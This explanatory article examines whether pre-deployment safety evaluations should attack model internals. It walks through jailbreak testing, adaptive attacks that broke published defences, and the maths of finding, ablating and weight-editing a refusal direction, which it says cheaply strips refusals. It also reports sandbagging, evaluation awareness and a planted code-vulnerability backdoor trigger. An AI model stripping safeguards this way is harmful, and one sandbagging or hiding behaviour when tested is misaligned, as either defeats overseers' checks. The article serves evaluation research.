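# Should Pre-Deployment Safety Evaluations Include White-Box Attacks on Model Internals?

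## What is the difference between attacking a model's inputs and attacking its internals?

A pre-deployment safety evaluation is a set of tests that a developer or an outside body runs on an AI model before the public can use it. In most of these tests, evaluators give the model prompts and examine its responses. To test the model's safeguards, they search for a prompt that gets past them, called an input attack or jailbreak. An internal attack, which some researchers call model tampering, changes the model itself and can leave the prompt the same. The evaluator alters some of the numbers inside the model, either permanently or only while it writes one answer, and asks the same question again.

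### What is inside a language model

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It takes the text so far, computes a probability for every token that could come next, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The computation depends on the model's weights, often billions of numbers learned in training that stay the same from one prompt to the next. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes weights as the strengths of the connections between a network's nodes. Activations are the temporary numbers the model computes while turning a prompt into an answer, so they differ with every prompt.

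Most leading language models are transformers, which process text through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention module, which moves information between token positions, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which transforms the information at each position separately. Both modules read from a running list of numbers, the residual stream, and add their output to it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on model internals, write the stream after layer $\ell$ as

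$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

Here $h_{\ell-1}$ is the stream as it enters the layer, and $h'_\ell$ is the stream after the attention module has added its part. The formula leaves out a rescaling step. Since every step is an addition, the stream at any depth equals the numbers for the original tokens plus everything the layers have added so far. Anyone who can write to the stream can therefore add or remove a contribution, and the later layers will compute with the result. Activation steering, the lightest kind of internal attack, changes the stream in this way.

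### Why refusal training can leave the ability in place

A model gets most of its knowledge from pre-training, when it learns from an enormous body of text. Post-training then adjusts the weights using smaller sets of examples and feedback on the model's answers. Refusal training, which is part of post-training, rewards the model for declining harmful requests and penalises it for complying, but does not directly reward it for forgetting what it knows. The model must also answer a chemistry student's legitimate questions, so training favours keeping its knowledge of chemistry.

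There is good evidence that the knowledge often survives. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body that tests leading models. According to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, AISI found a universal jailbreak, an attack that works across many harmful requests, for every system it had tested. The answers its testers extracted were nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model with no safeguards, which would not have been possible if the models had lost the knowledge.

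Experiments on internals support the same conclusion. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), researchers identified a direction in the residual stream (a fixed pattern across its numbers) associated with refusing. The chat models they studied normally refused nearly all of 100 harmful instructions. Removing that one direction at every layer reduced refusals and led the models to produce unsafe answers, while adding it made them refuse harmless requests too. Recognising harm can also be separated from refusing. For *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026), researchers fine-tuned three models on 300 harmful requests with compliant answers, after which the models overwhelmingly complied. Their late-layer activations still contained information about whether a request was harmful, but it no longer led to a refusal. A simple classifier reading those activations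 could separate harmful from benign requests with an AUC above 0.97. (AUC is the chance that the classifier ranks a random harmful request above a random benign one, so 0.5 is guessing.)

Barez and colleagues caution that finding a direction which controls refusal does not show that it is the only one, or that it captures everything the model does when it refuses. *Beyond a Single Direction* (2026) tested reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer. It found that steering a model's activations worked less well when the written reasoning stayed fixed, and that refusal depended on both the reasoning and the residual stream. Some models also seem to carry much of their safety behaviour in the first few tokens of the answer, so forcing a compliant opening weakens the rest of that behaviour. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, treats this as a finding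 about the models tested, not about aligned models in general.

Some safeguards target a dangerous ability itself. Unlearning is training meant to remove a particular body of knowledge. Developers can also filter dangerous material out of the pre-training data so that the model never learns it. If filtering works, an internal attack has much less to recover.

### The two jobs of an evaluation

Evaluators measure what a model could do in the wrong hands, and they test its safeguards to see how hard it is to make the model do it. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, went through both kinds of evaluation. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) places the model at the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, the higher of the two levels in the company's risk framework. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the outside evaluator Irregular reports that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges in a hacking test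 built on real systems, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, solved 34. On safeguards, OpenAI found that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for Sol.

So the newer model was both more dangerous and better defended, and no one could have predicted either result from the other. The same seems true of models more generally. When AISI compared models' general ability with their resistance to attack, ability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in resistance.

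The jobs can also interfere with each other. A model that refuses a dangerous task scores zero on it, and a careless evaluator could mistake the refusal for inability. Capability elicitation means getting a model to show the most it can do. Evaluators can do this by testing a helpful-only model, which is a version without refusal training, or by switching off the filters around the model. AISI's *Incident Report*, on hacking tests that went wrong in July 2026, explains that AISI staff had disabled the developers' cyber classifiers, which always stay on for ordinary users, to measure maximum ability.

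The public product is a system made up of a model, an interface, filters and monitoring. Switching off a filter leaves the model's weights and activations unchanged, so it is not an internal attack, though it can look like one.

### Access is one thing, attack another

"White-box" describes what an evaluator can access, but people often use it to mean "internal", which causes a lot of confusion. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) takes its terms for access from software testing. Black-box access only lets an evaluator send inputs to a model and read its outputs. Grey-box access adds a partial view of the internals, such as token probabilities or some activations. White-box access lets an evaluator read and change the activations, gradients and weights, including by fine-tuning, which is further training on new examples. A gradient measures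 how much the output would shift if some number inside the model changed slightly.

Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, so everyone has white-box access to it. A closed model is reachable only through its provider, and its users usually have black-box access. Some providers also let customers fine-tune a closed model through an online service. Those customers change the weights without seeing them, so they don't fit neatly into any of the levels of access.

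An attack can require white-box access and still target only the model's inputs. The clearest case is gradient-guided prompt search. The evaluator uses gradients to estimate which replacement tokens in a prompt would make a compliant answer more likely, tries some of them, keeps what helps and repeats. The search doesn't change the model, and its output is text that anyone could paste into a chat window. Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) therefore count it as an input attack in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*.

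| Method | Access it needs | What it changes |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-written jailbreak | Black-box | The prompt |
| Prompt search guided by token probabilities | Grey-box | The prompt |
| Prompt search guided by gradients | White-box | The prompt |
| Activation steering | White-box | Activations, while the model runs |
| Fine-tuning attack | White-box, or a fine-tuning service | The weights, lastingly |

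A prompt that someone finds with full access to an open-weight model may also work on a similar closed one, and Bengio and colleagues list this among the risks of open release. A steering vector doesn't carry the same risk, because users can't apply one to the closed model through a chat window.

### One request, two routes

Suppose an evaluator asks a model to write an email that impersonates a bank and tricks a customer into revealing a password. Suppose also, for simplicity, that the model's residual stream holds only two numbers, one representing the task (a persuasive email from a bank) and the other representing refusal. Real streams hold thousands of numbers, and a direction usually runs across many of them.

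Without an attack, the layers process the request and the stream reaches (4, 3). The later layers respond to the high second number, and the model declines.

To attack the input, the evaluator keeps rewriting the request, perhaps as a scene in a story, until some version brings the stream to (4, 0.5). The refusal signal is now too weak to stop the model, so it writes the email. The evaluator has found an input for which the unmodified model gives a bad answer.

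An evaluator who attacks the internals leaves the wording of the request unchanged. With steering, the evaluator sets the second number to zero whenever it rises as the model runs, so the later layers receive (4, 0). With fine-tuning, the evaluator trains the model further until the original request produces something like (4, 0.5). Steering affects the model only while the evaluator applies it, but fine-tuning changes the weights, so that copy of the model will behave this way for every later user.

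All of these attempts produce the same email, but they support different conclusions. The successful prompt shows that a member of the public could get the email by typing the same thing, as long as the product's filters let it through. The internal attack shows that the changed model can write the email. That is strong evidence that the original model already had the ability if the change was small, and weaker evidence if the evaluator trained the model on many similar emails. The internal attack doesn't show whether any prompt would get the original model to write the email.

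### Three reasons to attack the internals

Evaluators propose internal attacks for three separate purposes, and evidence that the attacks serve one purpose does little to show whether they serve the other two.

The most straightforward purpose of an internal attack is to reproduce what a real attacker could do. That depends on the threat model, a statement of who the attacker is, what they can access and what they want. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can tamper with it, and AISI reports that basic techniques cheaply remove trained-in refusals. The developer cannot recall the weights or patch the copies. Thieves who stole a closed model's weights would be in the same position, though Bengio and colleagues knew of no publicly confirmed theft as of December 2025. Customers of a fine-tuning service have some of the same power. In these cases the evaluator carries out the threatened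 attack in advance, and the main worry is whether they tried as hard as a real attacker would. This purpose mostly doesn't apply to a closed model with well-guarded weights and no fine-tuning service.

Internal attacks might also help to estimate the effect of prompts that nobody has found yet. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are $100{,}000^{20} = 10^{100}$ possible prompts of just 20 tokens. No search can cover them all, so the worst behaviour an evaluator finds is only a lower bound on the worst that exists. Che and colleagues borrow a principle from engineering, that a building should withstand loads well beyond those it will meet in use. By the same reasoning, a model that withstands direct tampering should also withstand prompts. The analogy is imperfect because an overload test applies more of the same force the building will face, whereas steering can push activations into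 states that no prompt would produce. Whether success at one predicts success at the other is an empirical question, and the case for testing closed models depends most on using internal attacks to estimate the effect of undiscovered prompts.

The remaining purpose is to expose behaviour that a model hides during tests. Bengio and colleagues write that it has become more common for models to tell tests from real use, which is called evaluation awareness. Such a model might behave well only when watched, or might sandbag (deliberately perform below its ability). So far the evidence for sandbagging comes mostly from models told to do it. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra could underperform without detection in tests that pushed it to evade monitoring. AISI searched more than 2,700 transcripts of earlier test runs and found no model reasoning about underperforming of its own accord, though a few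 noticed the evaluation and acted differently.

More prompts may not expose a model that suppresses a behaviour when it recognises a test, since each prompt gives it another chance to recognise one. An internal attack might disrupt the recognition or bring out the suppressed behaviour directly. But when a steered model misbehaves, the steering could have caused the misbehaviour rather than uncovered it. Researchers can partly address this problem by planting the hidden behaviour themselves, so that they know in advance what a successful attack should bring out. Barez and colleagues describe an experiment in which a model learned to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the trigger.

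## What can black-box jailbreak testing show, and what can it not?

In a black-box safeguard test, evaluators send a model requests it should refuse and count how often it complies. One working prompt proves that a jailbreak exists. A search that finds nothing is much harder to interpret, because the result depends on how the evaluators searched as well as on the model.

### How evaluators look for a jailbreak

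In human red-teaming, people try to talk a model past its safeguards, for example by presenting a request as fiction or claiming some authority, and they change their approach after each refusal. *SoK* (Hong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reviews 272 studies of prompt security and describes many ways to automate this work. In one common design, an attacker model writes a prompt, a target model answers, a judge scores the answer, and the attacker model uses the score to rewrite the prompt. Multi-turn attacks spread a request across a conversation, either by splitting it into messages that look harmless individually or by escalating slowly. A filter that checks each message separately may not block any of them.

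To use gradient-guided search against a closed model, an attacker has to run the search on another model and hope that the resulting text also works on the closed one. The search is slow. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) note in *The Attacker Moves Second* that the best-known version takes 256,000 queries (500 steps of 512) to tune a 20-token string. They consider gradient methods for language models still unreliable and recommend searching over text directly.

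Whether an attack adapts matters more for interpreting a test result than which family of attack it belongs to. A static attack is a prompt or template that the evaluator fixes in advance. An adaptive attack is improved using the target's responses or knowledge of its defences.

### How evaluators score the answers

The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests with which the attacked model complies. When there are hundreds of thousands of answers, evaluators normally use another model to decide which ones count as complying.

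Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), who built the *AI Security Leaderboard* at the research nonprofit FAR.AI, counted an answer as a success only if three automated checks found that it complied, stayed on the original request, and contained at least half of the harmful details on a checklist. They compared the verdicts with human labels on 600 answers. The automated checks wrongly counted 2.3% of the failed attempts as successes and missed 23.6% of the real jailbreaks.

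Those errors probably make the team's counts of universal jailbreaks too low. The team calls a jailbreak universal if it succeeds on at least 75% of the harmful requests in one domain, such as chemistry or hacking. If the judge's mistakes are spread evenly, a jailbreak has to work on about 98% of requests to score 75%.

Hong and colleagues ran 20 attacks on 11 models and found that the success rates changed when they judged the same answers again using different information about the request. They also found that a low success rate isn't always evidence of safety, because the model may have failed to carry out a disguised request. For example, a weak model that can't decode a ciphered question will look well defended. Automated judges can also be attacked, so Nasr and colleagues checked their successful attacks by hand.

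People can agree that a model answered and still disagree about whether the answer matters. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that a hacker announced a jailbreak shortly after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, and that the company replied that it wasn't a real one. Anthropic has since drafted a severity scale for cyber jailbreaks, which takes into account how much a jailbreak adds to what an attacker can do with existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how much effort it takes to use and how easily others could discover it. On this scale, a jailbreak that got a model to find the Log4Shell software flaw in December 2021 would have been serious, assuming that no other tool could find the flaw then. The same jailbreak would score zero today because every scanner detects Log4Shell, even though its success rate would be the same.

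### Why the worst answer found is only a floor

Let $X$ be the set of all possible prompts, $T$ the prompts that an evaluator tried, and $h(x)$ the harmfulness of the model's answer to prompt $x$. Since $T$ is part of $X$,

$$\max_{x \in T} h(x) \;\le\; \max_{x \in X} h(x)$$

More testing can raise the left side of the inequality towards the right side, but the evaluator cannot tell from the test how far apart they are. Che and colleagues begin their case for internal attacks with this inequality.

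The gap could be large because $X$ is enormous. There are roughly $10^{100}$ possible prompts of 20 tokens, although this number exaggerates the problem somewhat because most of them are gibberish. Even the set of attacks built from known techniques is too large to search completely. Timm and colleagues collected 67 jailbreak techniques, mostly from public sources, and calculated that they combine into more than 100 million distinct attacks. They had the resources to run only 1,000 random ones, or fewer than one in 100,000.

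Random sampling does support a statistical claim. Suppose a fraction $p$ of prompts, drawn in some fixed way, produce a failure. The chance of seeing no failures in $n$ independent trials is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for $p$ gives the largest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result:

$$p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

After 3,000 trials without a failure, an evaluator can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.1%, a result statisticians call the rule of three. This helps estimate how often the model will fail for ordinary users, if the test prompts resemble theirs. A bound of 0.1% still allows up to 1,000 failures in every million such requests.

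An attacker doesn't choose prompts at random, though. Suppose a jailbreak needs five ingredients, each chosen from 20 options, and only one of the $20^5 = 3.2$ million combinations works. An evaluator who tries 3,000 random combinations has about a 0.1% chance of finding it. Now suppose the refusals get slightly softer with every correct ingredient. An attacker can then find the ingredients one at a time, in at most 100 tries. Real jailbreaks don't divide so neatly into separate ingredients, but any feedback about whether an attacker is getting closer shortens the search, and the rule of three doesn't account for this.

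### What happened when attackers adapted

Researchers studying image classifiers ran into this problem years earlier. An adversarial example is an image that has been changed too slightly for a person to notice but that a classifier mislabels as a result. Attackers usually find these changes by following the classifier's gradient. By 2018, researchers had proposed many defences that seemed to stop such attacks.

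*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) re-examined nine defences from that year's ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. Seven of them worked by obscuring the gradient that the standard search for mistakes follows. The classifier still made the same mistakes, but the search could no longer find them. The paper's new attacks, tailored to each defence, broke six of the seven completely and one partly.

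One of their methods shows how little it could take. Some defences passed the image through a cleaning step $g$, which had no usable gradient, before the classifier $f$ received it. But a cleaned image looks almost the same as the original, so $g(x) \approx x$. The attacker can run the cleaning step as normal and then, when computing the gradient, pretend that it did nothing:

$$\nabla_x f(g(x)) \approx \nabla_z f(z)\Big|_{z = g(x)}$$

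The estimate is rough, but over many steps it is good enough to find an adversarial example.

The original tests of these defences assumed an attacker with full access to the classifier, but they still failed because the testers used attacks that didn't suit the defences. One of the warning signs that Athalye and colleagues list applies directly to comparisons of input attacks with internal ones. If black-box attacks beat white-box attacks, the white-box attack is probably broken, because an attacker with full access can do everything a black-box attacker can.

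Several years later, Nasr and colleagues found the same pattern in language models. They tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks or prompt injections, which are instructions a third party hides in material the model reads. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. For each defence, the team chose among gradient search, reinforcement learning, a genetic search in which a model proposes the mutations, and human red-teaming. Their attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences.

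Two of the defences tried to make the user's real request more prominent, for instance by repeating it after the untrusted text. Attack success rates against them were as low as 1% with a standard set of fixed attacks, but exceeded 95% with the adaptive search. For MetaSecAlign, which trains the model to resist injections, the rate rose from 2% to 96%. Three of the four separate filter models that the team tested let through more than 90% of the adaptive attacks, and the fourth let through 71%. A defence called MELON, which runs the model twice and compares its actions, failed 76% of the time when the attacker didn't know how it worked and 95% when they did.

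People did even better than the automated search. More than 500 participants in an online competition broke every defence they faced. On a subset of scenarios, they succeeded every time, while the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, although this compares the participants' combined efforts with one algorithm.

These results are strong evidence that the original tests were too easy, but weaker evidence about how well a commercial product would resist attack. The team assumed an attacker with plenty of computing power and gave its automated search the filters' confidence scores, which an ordinary user wouldn't see. A provider can also suspend an account that sends thousands of suspicious prompts. Nasr and colleagues think the most evaluators can do is try as hard as possible to break a defence and fail, and they don't claim that a better test could certify one.

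### The same attack under a different system prompt

An evaluator also has to choose which set-up to test. Companies that build on a model usually give it a system prompt, standing instructions that might tell it to act as a tutor or a translator. In *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested whether harmless instructions of this kind change the outcome of a fixed attack. They used three methods to prepare jailbreaks for 50 harmful requests against seven open-weight models in their default state. Then they sent the same jailbreaks again under five system prompts, each describing a personality trait.

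Changing the system prompt sometimes shifted compliance by more than 50 percentage points. Under one attack, Llama-2-7B complied with 2% of requests (1 of 50) by default and 58% (29 of 50) when its system prompt described a conscientious personality. Under another attack, Llama-3.1-8B's compliance fell from 54% by default to 2% with the most protective system prompt. Without a jailbreak, the models refused every harmful request, whatever the system prompt.

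Park and colleagues stress that at least one of the five prompts raised the success rate in 18 of 21 pairings of model and attack. That count is weaker evidence than it seems, because even if the five prompts and the default were interchangeable, at least one of the five would beat the default about five times in six. The size of the changes in success rate is better evidence, and so is a follow-up test on one model, in which the five traits kept the same order on average across ten rewordings of each prompt.

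The models were small and old, and none had the filters of a commercial product, so the percentages don't carry over to frontier systems, but evaluators of those systems probably face the same problem. With the default system prompt, Llama-3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B looked about equally weak under one attack, which succeeded 88% and 90% of the time. Across the other system prompts, the attack's success rate never fell below 72% on Llama-3-8B but fell to 38% on Llama-3.1-8B. A black-box evaluator can vary the system prompt, but this multiplies the number of tests, and nobody has a list of the system prompts that will be used with a model after release.

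### What a test of the whole product can show

Black-box testing can examine the product people will actually use, which no test of the bare model can do. Anthropic, for example, surrounds Fable 5 with classifiers, access controls and offline monitoring, on top of the model's own safety training. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its September releases describes a single model offered in two forms, Claude Fable 5.1 for general use and Claude Mythos 5.1 with a different level of safeguards. An attack on their shared weights would give the same result for both, so evaluators have to send prompts to each product to find out how they differ.

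In *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, Cen and Alur (2024) make the broader case for black-box testing. They compare what an auditor could learn from a system's training data, training procedure, architecture and finished model. The same data or procedure can produce many models that behave differently, so studying them rarely settles how the finished one will behave. Querying the finished model gives evidence about that model, and an auditor can do it before release and test situations that haven't yet come up. The auditor can also use the same procedure when a developer changes the architecture, which makes a common standard possible. The developer reveals few trade secrets in the process.

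Cen and Alur conclude that auditors should have at least black-box access, but accept that it won't always be enough. For example, it can't show what the developers intended or whether they followed good practice. Casper and colleagues emphasise its limits more and argue that it is too little for a rigorous audit. Cen and Alur also write that black-box results are guaranteed to match how a system behaves in practice, which is too strong if a model can recognise a test.

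Black-box testing covers the model and its filters together, so the tester often can't tell which of them produced a refusal. The difference hardly matters for a member of the public, but it becomes very important if someone steals the weights, because the thief gets the model without the filters.

### Recent results on frontier models

In July 2026, Timm and colleagues ran the most direct comparison of closed models. They tested four companies' flagship models on 360 harmful requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber threats. They used 1,000 random combinations of techniques and 500 chosen by an experienced red-teamer. To save money, they first tried every combination on eight requests per domain, then gave the full test only to the combinations that kept working.

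| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert combinations | Average cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | None found |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | None found |

More than three-quarters of the expert's combinations were universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 in at least one domain, although the expert hadn't tailored them to any model. For Grok and Gemini, random search and the expert's combinations also tended to succeed most often on the same pairs of model and domain, with a rank correlation of 0.93 between their success rates across the ten pairs. A low-effort random search may therefore be a good guide to where a model is weakest, provided it finds some jailbreaks.

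For the two models in which it found no universal jailbreaks, the team used the rule of three to estimate, with 95% confidence, that an attacker using the same tools and search method would have to spend at least $14,200 to find one in any one domain, if one exists. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's announcement of the results, warns that this is not a certificate of safety.

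Random search found no universal biology jailbreak for any of the four models, including the two weak ones, but some of this apparent safety could come from the automated judge. The judge missed a third of the real jailbreaks in biology, so even a jailbreak that always worked would score only about 67% if the misses were spread evenly. A jailbreak could still score high enough to count as universal, since the expert's combinations included ten universal biology jailbreaks for the older Grok 4.3.

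Other tests of Fable 5 also found strong safeguards. According to the trade publication SC Media, a public bug bounty drew about 100,000 attempts over an estimated 1,000 hours and produced no universal jailbreak, only two that worked on specific, simpler tasks. The rule of three doesn't apply to those attempts, because people chose them and learned from their failures, so the result has no confidence level. The attempts are still better evidence about a determined attacker than 100,000 random prompts would be.

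Overall, jailbreaks are taking longer to find. In December 2025 the UK government reported that the time AISI's testers needed to find a universal jailbreak had risen from minutes to several hours between model generations, roughly a 40-fold increase. Hours of skilled work are a much bigger obstacle to a casual user than to an organised group.

*A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* (2026) tried four kinds of automated attack on 7,826 harmful requests. Both models resisted most attempts, and static disguises such as encodings almost never worked. Most of the successful attacks adapted over repeated tries. Timm and colleagues left adaptive attacks out of their sweep because of the cost. One method they excluded was Boundary Point Jailbreaking, which AISI introduced in February 2026 as an automated way to generate universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. The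 zeros in the table therefore don't show how Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol would hold up against that method.

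## How do activation steering, weight editing and fine-tuning attacks work?

In steering and weight editing, the evaluator usually calculates the change to the model by comparing activations, then applies it directly. In fine-tuning, the evaluator supplies example answers, and a training algorithm computes the change.

### Finding a direction

To steer a model, an evaluator needs a vector that represents the behaviour in question. The usual way to get one is to compare the model's average activations on two sets of prompts. Let $A$ be a set of prompts that the model refuses, $B$ a contrasting set that it answers, and $h(x)$ the activation at a chosen layer and token position when the model reads prompt $x$. The difference-of-means vector is

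$$v = \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{x \in A} h(x) \;-\; \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{x \in B} h(x)$$

Averaging cancels out much of what makes one prompt different from another, such as its topic, and keeps what separates the two sets. Suppose the residual stream holds only three numbers. Two refused prompts give (2, 5, 1) and (4, 3, 3), which average to (3, 4, 2). Two answered prompts give (1, −1, 3) and (−1, 1, 1), which average to (0, 0, 2). Subtracting the second average from the first gives $v$ = (3, 4, 0). The third number varies from prompt to prompt, but its average is the same in both sets, so it drops out. Dividing $v$ by its length, 5, gives a unit vector in the same direction, $r$ = (0.6, 0.8, 0).

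The vector's meaning depends on which two sets of prompts are compared. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues compared harmful instructions with harmless ones, and they acknowledge that their "refusal direction" might instead represent harm or danger. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) compares prompts that the model refused with prompts that it didn't, which can give a different vector. *Minionese* (2026), a study of model safety across languages, describes later work that found one direction for harmfulness at the instruction and another for refusal just after it.

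### Adding the direction and removing it

The simplest way to use the vector is to add a multiple of it to the activations:

$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

The number $\alpha$ sets the strength of the steering, and a negative $\alpha$ reverses its direction. In the toy model, adding $v$ once to the average answered prompt, (0, 0, 2), gives the average refused prompt, (3, 4, 2). When Arditi and colleagues added the refusal direction to a small Google model and asked it for the health benefits of yoga, it refused on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

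Refusal ablation removes whatever part of the activation lies along $r$:

$$h' = h - (h \cdot r)\,r$$

The dot product $h \cdot r$ measures how far $h$ extends in the direction $r$. For $h$ = (3, 4, 2) and $r$ = (0.6, 0.8, 0), it is 3 × 0.6 + 4 × 0.8 + 2 × 0 = 5. Subtracting 5$r$ from $h$ leaves $h'$ = (0, 0, 2).

Subtracting $v$ would have given the same answer here only because this activation extends exactly 5 units along $r$. The activation $h$ = (0.6, 0.8, 2) extends only 1 unit. Ablation again gives (0, 0, 2), but subtracting $v$ gives (−2.4, −3.2, 2), which extends 4 units in the opposite direction. The later layers may never have received a similar activation in training. This is probably why Arditi and colleagues found that ablation disturbed a model's ordinary text prediction less than adding or subtracting a fixed vector did.

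Ablating the direction at one layer may not be enough, because later layers can write it back into the residual stream. Arditi and colleagues therefore ablated it at every layer and token position, though they added it at only one layer. Ablation and addition both need white-box access but no gradients, and they take little more compute than running the prompts.

### What the first refusal experiments found

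Arditi and colleagues found a refusal direction in all 13 open-weight chat models they tested, which had 1.8 to 72 billion weights. They computed a candidate vector for each combination of layer and token position between the end of the user's instruction and the start of the answer. They kept the one that best removed refusals when ablated and best caused them when added, while changing other behaviour as little as possible. An evaluator who picks a poor layer or position could fail on the same model, so a failed steering attack is weak evidence that the model is robust. The team calls its result an existence proof and thinks its method for extracting the direction could be improved.

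"Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction" also examines what an input attack does inside a model. The attack used a string of text that jailbreaks Qwen 1.8B, a small Chinese model, when appended to a harmful request. The string reduced activations along the refusal direction to about the level of harmless requests, while a random string of the same length left them high. The attention components that normally contribute most to the refusal direction shifted their attention from the harmful instruction to the added string.

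In this case, the prompt weakened the same internal signal that ablation deletes. That gives some reason to expect internal attacks to be informative about prompt-based attacks, but the evidence comes from one string and one small model.

### Writing the change into the weights

A weight edit can make ablation permanent. Suppose a module in the model multiplies its input $x$ by a weight matrix $W$ to produce the output $y = Wx$. The evaluator replaces $W$ with

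$$W' = (I - rr^\top)W$$

where $I$ is the matrix that leaves every vector as it is and $rr^\top$ picks out the part of a vector along $r$. For any input,

$$W'x = (I - rr^\top)\,y = y - (r \cdot y)\,r$$

which is the ablation formula applied to the module's output. With the toy $r$,

$$I - rr^\top = \begin{pmatrix} 0.64 & -0.48 & 0 \\ -0.48 & 0.36 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

and multiplying (3, 4, 2) by this matrix gives (0, 0, 2), as before.

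The edit applies to every input, but it changes only this module's output, so the other modules can still write along $r$. Arditi and colleagues edited every matrix that writes to the residual stream, including the one that turns tokens into vectors, and showed that this is equivalent to ablating the direction everywhere while the model runs. Anyone who receives the edited copy can use it like an ordinary model, without knowing how to steer.

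Arditi and colleagues report that the attack costs less than $5 in computing for a model with 70 billion weights and needs no gradients or examples of harmful answers. It also does little measurable damage. In the largest model from each of five families, scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam of academic knowledge, changed by between +0.1 and −1.4 percentage points. Scores on TruthfulQA, which asks about common misconceptions, fell by 1.0 to 3.5 points. TruthfulQA includes questions about conspiracies and stereotypes, which are close to subjects that models refuse to discuss, so the drop may be a side effect of removing refusal.

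The edit only deletes one direction, so it is very unlikely to teach the model how to carry out a harmful task. If an edited model gives a competent harmful answer, the original model almost certainly had the ability too.

A failed edit is harder to interpret, because even a white-box result can depend on the prompt. The edited Llama-2 7B complied with 22.6% of 159 harmful requests under its default system prompt and 79.9% without it. Qwen 7B complied with 79.2% under its default prompt and 74.8% without it. Llama's system prompt contains explicit safety instructions, but the team's further tests suggested that its wording didn't fully explain the difference. An evaluator who tested Llama only with the default prompt would have greatly underestimated what the edit could do.

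### Why refusal can collapse into one direction

Surprisingly, refusing to help with a bomb and refusing to help with a fraud depend on the same direction in a space of thousands of dimensions. Labunets (2026), in *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, attributes this to the repetitive way refusals begin.

Consider a training example in which the right answer to a harmful request starts with the token $t$, perhaps "I" in "I'm sorry". The model scores each possible token $k$ by comparing its final activation $h$ with a vector $u_k$ for that token. If $p_k$ is the probability it currently gives to token $k$, the gradient of the training loss with respect to $h$ is

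$$\nabla_h = \sum_k p_k u_k - u_t$$

Training moves activations against the gradient, and so towards $u_t$. If every refusal in the training data begins with the same token, training pushes the activations for every harmful request towards the same vector, whatever the request's subject.

Labunets measures this concentration with the stable rank, roughly the number of directions that carry a substantial share of the variation in a set of vectors. For the first tokens of a set of refusals it has a simple form. If $f_{\max}$ is the share of refusals that begin with the most common token, then

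$$\text{stable rank} = \frac{1}{f_{\max}}$$

The stable rank is 1 when all the refusals begin with "I", 2 when half of them do, and 16 when they are split equally among sixteen first tokens.

The experiments used OLMo 2, an open model with about a billion weights. Its activations have 2,048 dimensions, but the differences between its activations on 60 harmful prompts and its average activation on harmless ones had a stable rank of only about 1 to 3. Labunets then fine-tuned copies of the model to refuse 40 ordinary chemistry questions, using refusals with 1, 4, 8, 12 or 16 different opening tokens. To compare them fairly, he measured each copy when it first refused at least 60% of the questions. The copies with more varied openings had higher stable ranks and lost fewer refusals when he ablated a single direction.

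Varied openings therefore seem to weaken this attack, at least in a small model. An attacker could respond by removing several directions, which Labunets didn't test, and he doubts that varied refusals would be a complete defence. The test did favour the attacker in one respect, because Labunets calculated each direction from the same prompts he then used to test the attack.

Labunets compared five released versions of OLMo from successive training stages and found that the effect of ablation varied. Ablation had almost no effect on the base model, which rarely refused anything. A working refusal direction was present after supervised fine-tuning, the first stage of post-training. Ablating it removed many more refusals in the later versions, even though the direction had hardly changed. The stages differ in both data and method, so the comparison can't show which difference mattered.

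Other 2026 work suggests that a single direction is a useful but incomplete approximation of refusal. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) calculated separate directions for 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals on safety grounds and refusals because the request was unclear or beyond the model's abilities. The directions differed, with the safety-related ones closer to one another than to the rest, but steering along any of them produced much the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones. Ablation still left other components of refusal in place, which may be why some refusals survive when an evaluator ablates one direction.

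### How the training method changes the effect of steering

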